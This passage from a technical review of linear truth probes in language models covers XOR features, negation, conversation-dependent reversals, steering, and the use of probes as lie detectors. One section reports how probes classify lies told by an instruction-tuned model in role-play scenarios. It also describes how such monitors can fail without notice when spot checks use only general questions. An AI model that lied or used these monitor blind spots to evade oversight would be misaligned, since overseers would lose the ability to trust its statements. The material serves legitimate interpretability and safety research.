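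*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether failures to generalise across negation come from the probe or from the language model. It trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negated versions, using one chosen layer from each of several Llama models of different capability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found strong generalisation across simple logical transformations and weaker generalisation to question-answering benchmarks. The layer-by-layer results suggest that comparing models at one layer each is risky, since two models could differ only in how early the general direction becomes dominant.

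### The dispute over XORs

If language models represent the XOR of truth and negation, they might represent other XORs too. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that a model did this in a setting his team had studied, even though it had no obvious use for the XORs. Marks thought the idea was absurd and ran experiments in January 2024 to disprove it, but the results convinced him that Shah was right.

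Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of his statements about cities and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The statements then varied in three features: the name, the presence of "not", and truth. At layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes read the XORs of these features perfectly or almost perfectly in every case he tried. The XOR of truth and negation may simply be whether the city and country are associated, but the XOR of the name and negation has no natural meaning.

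In the first of his two main controls, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the affirmative ones. This removes the linear signal for negation, but probes could still read "Alice XOR not", so they didn't depend on that signal.

In the second, he shuffled the weights within each parameter matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys what the model learned in training. He took the results as evidence that XORs don't arise just because the activations have many dimensions. Some scores in this experiment fell well below chance because of the train-test dependence described earlier.

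#### Why do ordinary probes transfer?

The readable XORs puzzled Marks because they seemed to imply that almost any change of topic or style would ruin a probe. Suppose features a and b and their XOR have directions of equal length, all at right angles. If b is false throughout the training data, a and the XOR have identical labels, so a probe for a gives both directions equal weight. Where b is true, the XOR's labels are the reverse of a's, so its contribution cancels that of a and accuracy falls to chance. But Marks's truth probe, trained on statements beginning with "Alice:", worked on those beginning with "Bob:", though it transferred less well from affirmative to negated statements.

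Shah replied that basic features are more prominent than features derived from them. If the direction for a is twice as long as the direction for the XOR, the XOR reduces the probe's margin but does not reverse its answers. If the clusters are round and their spread equals the length of the XOR's direction, the AUC falls only from 0.999 to 0.97. Marks's data fit this explanation. When directions are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, negation lay along the first and the name along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

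Shah offered two reasons for the difference. Training may devote more of the network's resources to basic features because they are more useful for predicting text. XORs may instead be side effects of messy computation and become weaker as more features are combined. Marks agreed that prominence would help but was still puzzled about why models computed so many apparently useless XORs.

He also worried about the number of XORs, because n features have about 2ⁿ of them. A mathematical argument in the comments on his post shows that linear probes can read every XOR of n independent features without error only if the activation has at least 2^(n/2) coordinates. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 coordinates are enough for at most 24 features, so a model of that size that represents hundreds of features can make only a small fraction of their XORs readable.

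#### Random networks and failed replications

Another commenter passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised MLP layers. XORs of the inputs became linearly readable when the features were duplicated across the input. This seems to conflict with the result from Marks's shuffled network, but the two experiments used different inputs, and Marks accepted that real models might store features more redundantly than he had expected. A third commenter argued that random weights were a poor test because training may favour general-purpose representations from which a probe can read many combinations of features.

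XOR probes were also less accurate in other tests. One commenter probed a different language model for the XOR of a name and the sentiment of an Amazon review. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the XOR, which a probe could achieve by reading only the OR. For the small model Pythia-70M, commenters reported that XOR probes beat 75% only at the last layer, after 16,000 training steps.

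#### A readable XOR is not conditional linearity

A linear probe can read the XOR of a and b when w is large relative to the spread of the clusters. Conditional linearity also requires u to be too small for a pooled probe to use, so a readable XOR doesn't show that a model has conditionally linear features. If u, v and w point in three independent directions, the four group means form a tetrahedron. A flat surface can separate them however they are labelled, so a pooled probe can read a, b and their XOR. In the four-cluster picture, u is missing, so the means lie in a plane and a flat surface can't separate them for some labellings. Readable XORs are what one would expect from a model with enough room to keep u as well as w.

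### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A truth direction can depend on the preceding text as well as on whether a sentence is negated. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a logistic probe on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They balanced the questions so that always favouring one word wouldn't help the probe.

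In a warm-up experiment, the conversation began with an instruction to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day". A probe trained without this context soon began scoring non-factual answers higher than factual ones. It might have been reading which answer the model was about to give. For their later experiments, the researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and looked for a layer where one direction worked in both contexts. As with negation, training on varied data revealed a usable direction shared across contexts.

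In longer conversations, this more robust probe still reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, though it continued to separate factual from non-factual answers to general science questions. One conversation was about the model's own consciousness. In another, the model's side described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god.

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality was reliably readable, and persisted in later layers. It occurred whether the model had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had replayed a script from another model. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

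Lampinen and colleagues chose the topic questions because they expected the conversation to change the answers. The experiments therefore show that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Some questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", also have debatable answers, although the researchers meant the chakra conversation to provide clearer cases.

To establish conditional linearity, the researchers would also need to show that a pooled probe fails when trained on topic questions from both before and after the conversation. The direction may instead have a stable meaning, such as "true according to the character being played". The researchers consider role-playing a plausible explanation, in which case the probe's direction would stay the same but stop tracking factual truth once the character holds false beliefs.

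### Does the architecture favour fixed directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers should represent many features in the same way in every context. An attention head copies information between positions by multiplying activations by a fixed matrix, and the final layer uses another fixed matrix to score possible next words. Because these matrices are the same in every context, a feature has to appear in a consistent form for them to pass it on reliably.

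The paper's theorem is about what it calls communicable features. For such a feature, some weighted sum of a fixed matrix's outputs gives the same number in every context where the feature has the same value. That sum is also a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so activations from two contexts with the same feature value have the same score along one fixed direction and can differ only at right angles to it. The paper concludes that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on context.

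The definition requires a weighted sum that gives the feature in every context. Such a sum is itself a successful pooled probe, so the theorem covers only features that a pooled probe can read. It doesn't rule out disc colour in Othello-GPT or "country" at BlueDot's puzzle layer. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used by nonlinear parts of a transformer, such as the computation that determines which positions an attention head attends to, may not have fixed directions.

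Their experiment gives better evidence that linear readers encourage linear features. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier studies had found in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear output can still develop linear structure, but doesn't have to. The middle layers of a language model feed both attention heads and MLP layers, so both kinds of reader influence how they represent features.

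Saurez and colleagues also tested whether the activation for a class name, such as "France", could classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without further training. In LLaMA3-8B, the best attention head was 83% accurate among five countries and 52% among six emotions. Reporting the best of many heads inflates these scores somewhat. The eight tasks didn't include negation or long conversations, the two settings where other researchers found reversals. Still, the truth results fit a modest version of the argument, since the general direction overtakes the reversing one in later layers, closer to the linear output.

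### Probes as monitors

Developers could use a truth probe to monitor a model for lies, but only if the probe works in conversations unlike its training data. Bürger and colleagues tested this with role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent knows that a house has termites. They trained probes on simple affirmative and negated factual statements, then applied them to 55 clearly truthful replies and 49 clear lies from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

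| Probe | Truthful replies classified correctly | Lies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| General direction plus negation score | 97% | 91% |
| Ordinary logistic probe | 91% | 57% |

The logistic probe's accuracy on lies varied with the training sample, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The two probes had performed almost equally on unseen topics, so the ordinary test did not reveal the gap between them on lies. The general direction ranked lies and truthful replies almost perfectly, and its remaining errors came mainly from a threshold that didn't transfer. The logistic probe's AUC was only about 0.86, so its direction transferred poorly too. Neither failure was a reversal, and the training data for both probes included negated statements.

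The scenarios also confound lying with having a reason to lie. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie, and the probe based on the general direction classified 82% of those correctly on average. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't merely detect the incentive, but the sample is very small.

The reversals during conversations would be harder to notice, because the probe still worked on general science questions. A developer who checked a monitor by inserting a few standard factual questions would have found nothing wrong. The check also needs to include questions about the current topic and report a separate AUC for each type of question.

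Adding training examples from a context where the probe fails can help, as it did for negation and opposite day, but the probe may still fail in other new contexts, as the later conversations showed. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes trained on one task failed on others, while training on more than 40 varied datasets improved transfer. All the measured failures described here come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their frequency in the largest current systems is unknown.

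### Steering along one direction

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Marks and Tegmark used their probe directions to make LLaMA-2 treat false Spanish translations as true. On their scale, 0 means steering had no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones. They compared the weights of logistic probes with the vector from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones.

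| Training statements | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well a direction will steer a model. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, but the mean difference had a much larger effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding negated statements improved steering in every city comparison. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the same translations but weakened steering in every comparison.

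These tests steered only affirmative statements, so they don't show whether the same vector has the opposite effect on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* leaves interventions on its two directions to future work. Lampinen and colleagues come closer to the signed intervention test described for the BlueDot network. They report that steering along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

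A steering vector can also change concepts other than its target. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied their representations in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The linear probe for each concept read that concept accurately and was at chance on the others, and most individual features from sparse autoencoders were sensitive to only one concept. Yet steering the feature that best matched a concept often changed several concepts in the output.

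These side effects are a different problem from conditional linearity. If the effect of steering one feature depended on the value of another, steering both together should give a different result from the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues found almost no such interactions, which is mild evidence against strongly conditional directions for these four concepts, though it comes from two small models and short artificial sentences.
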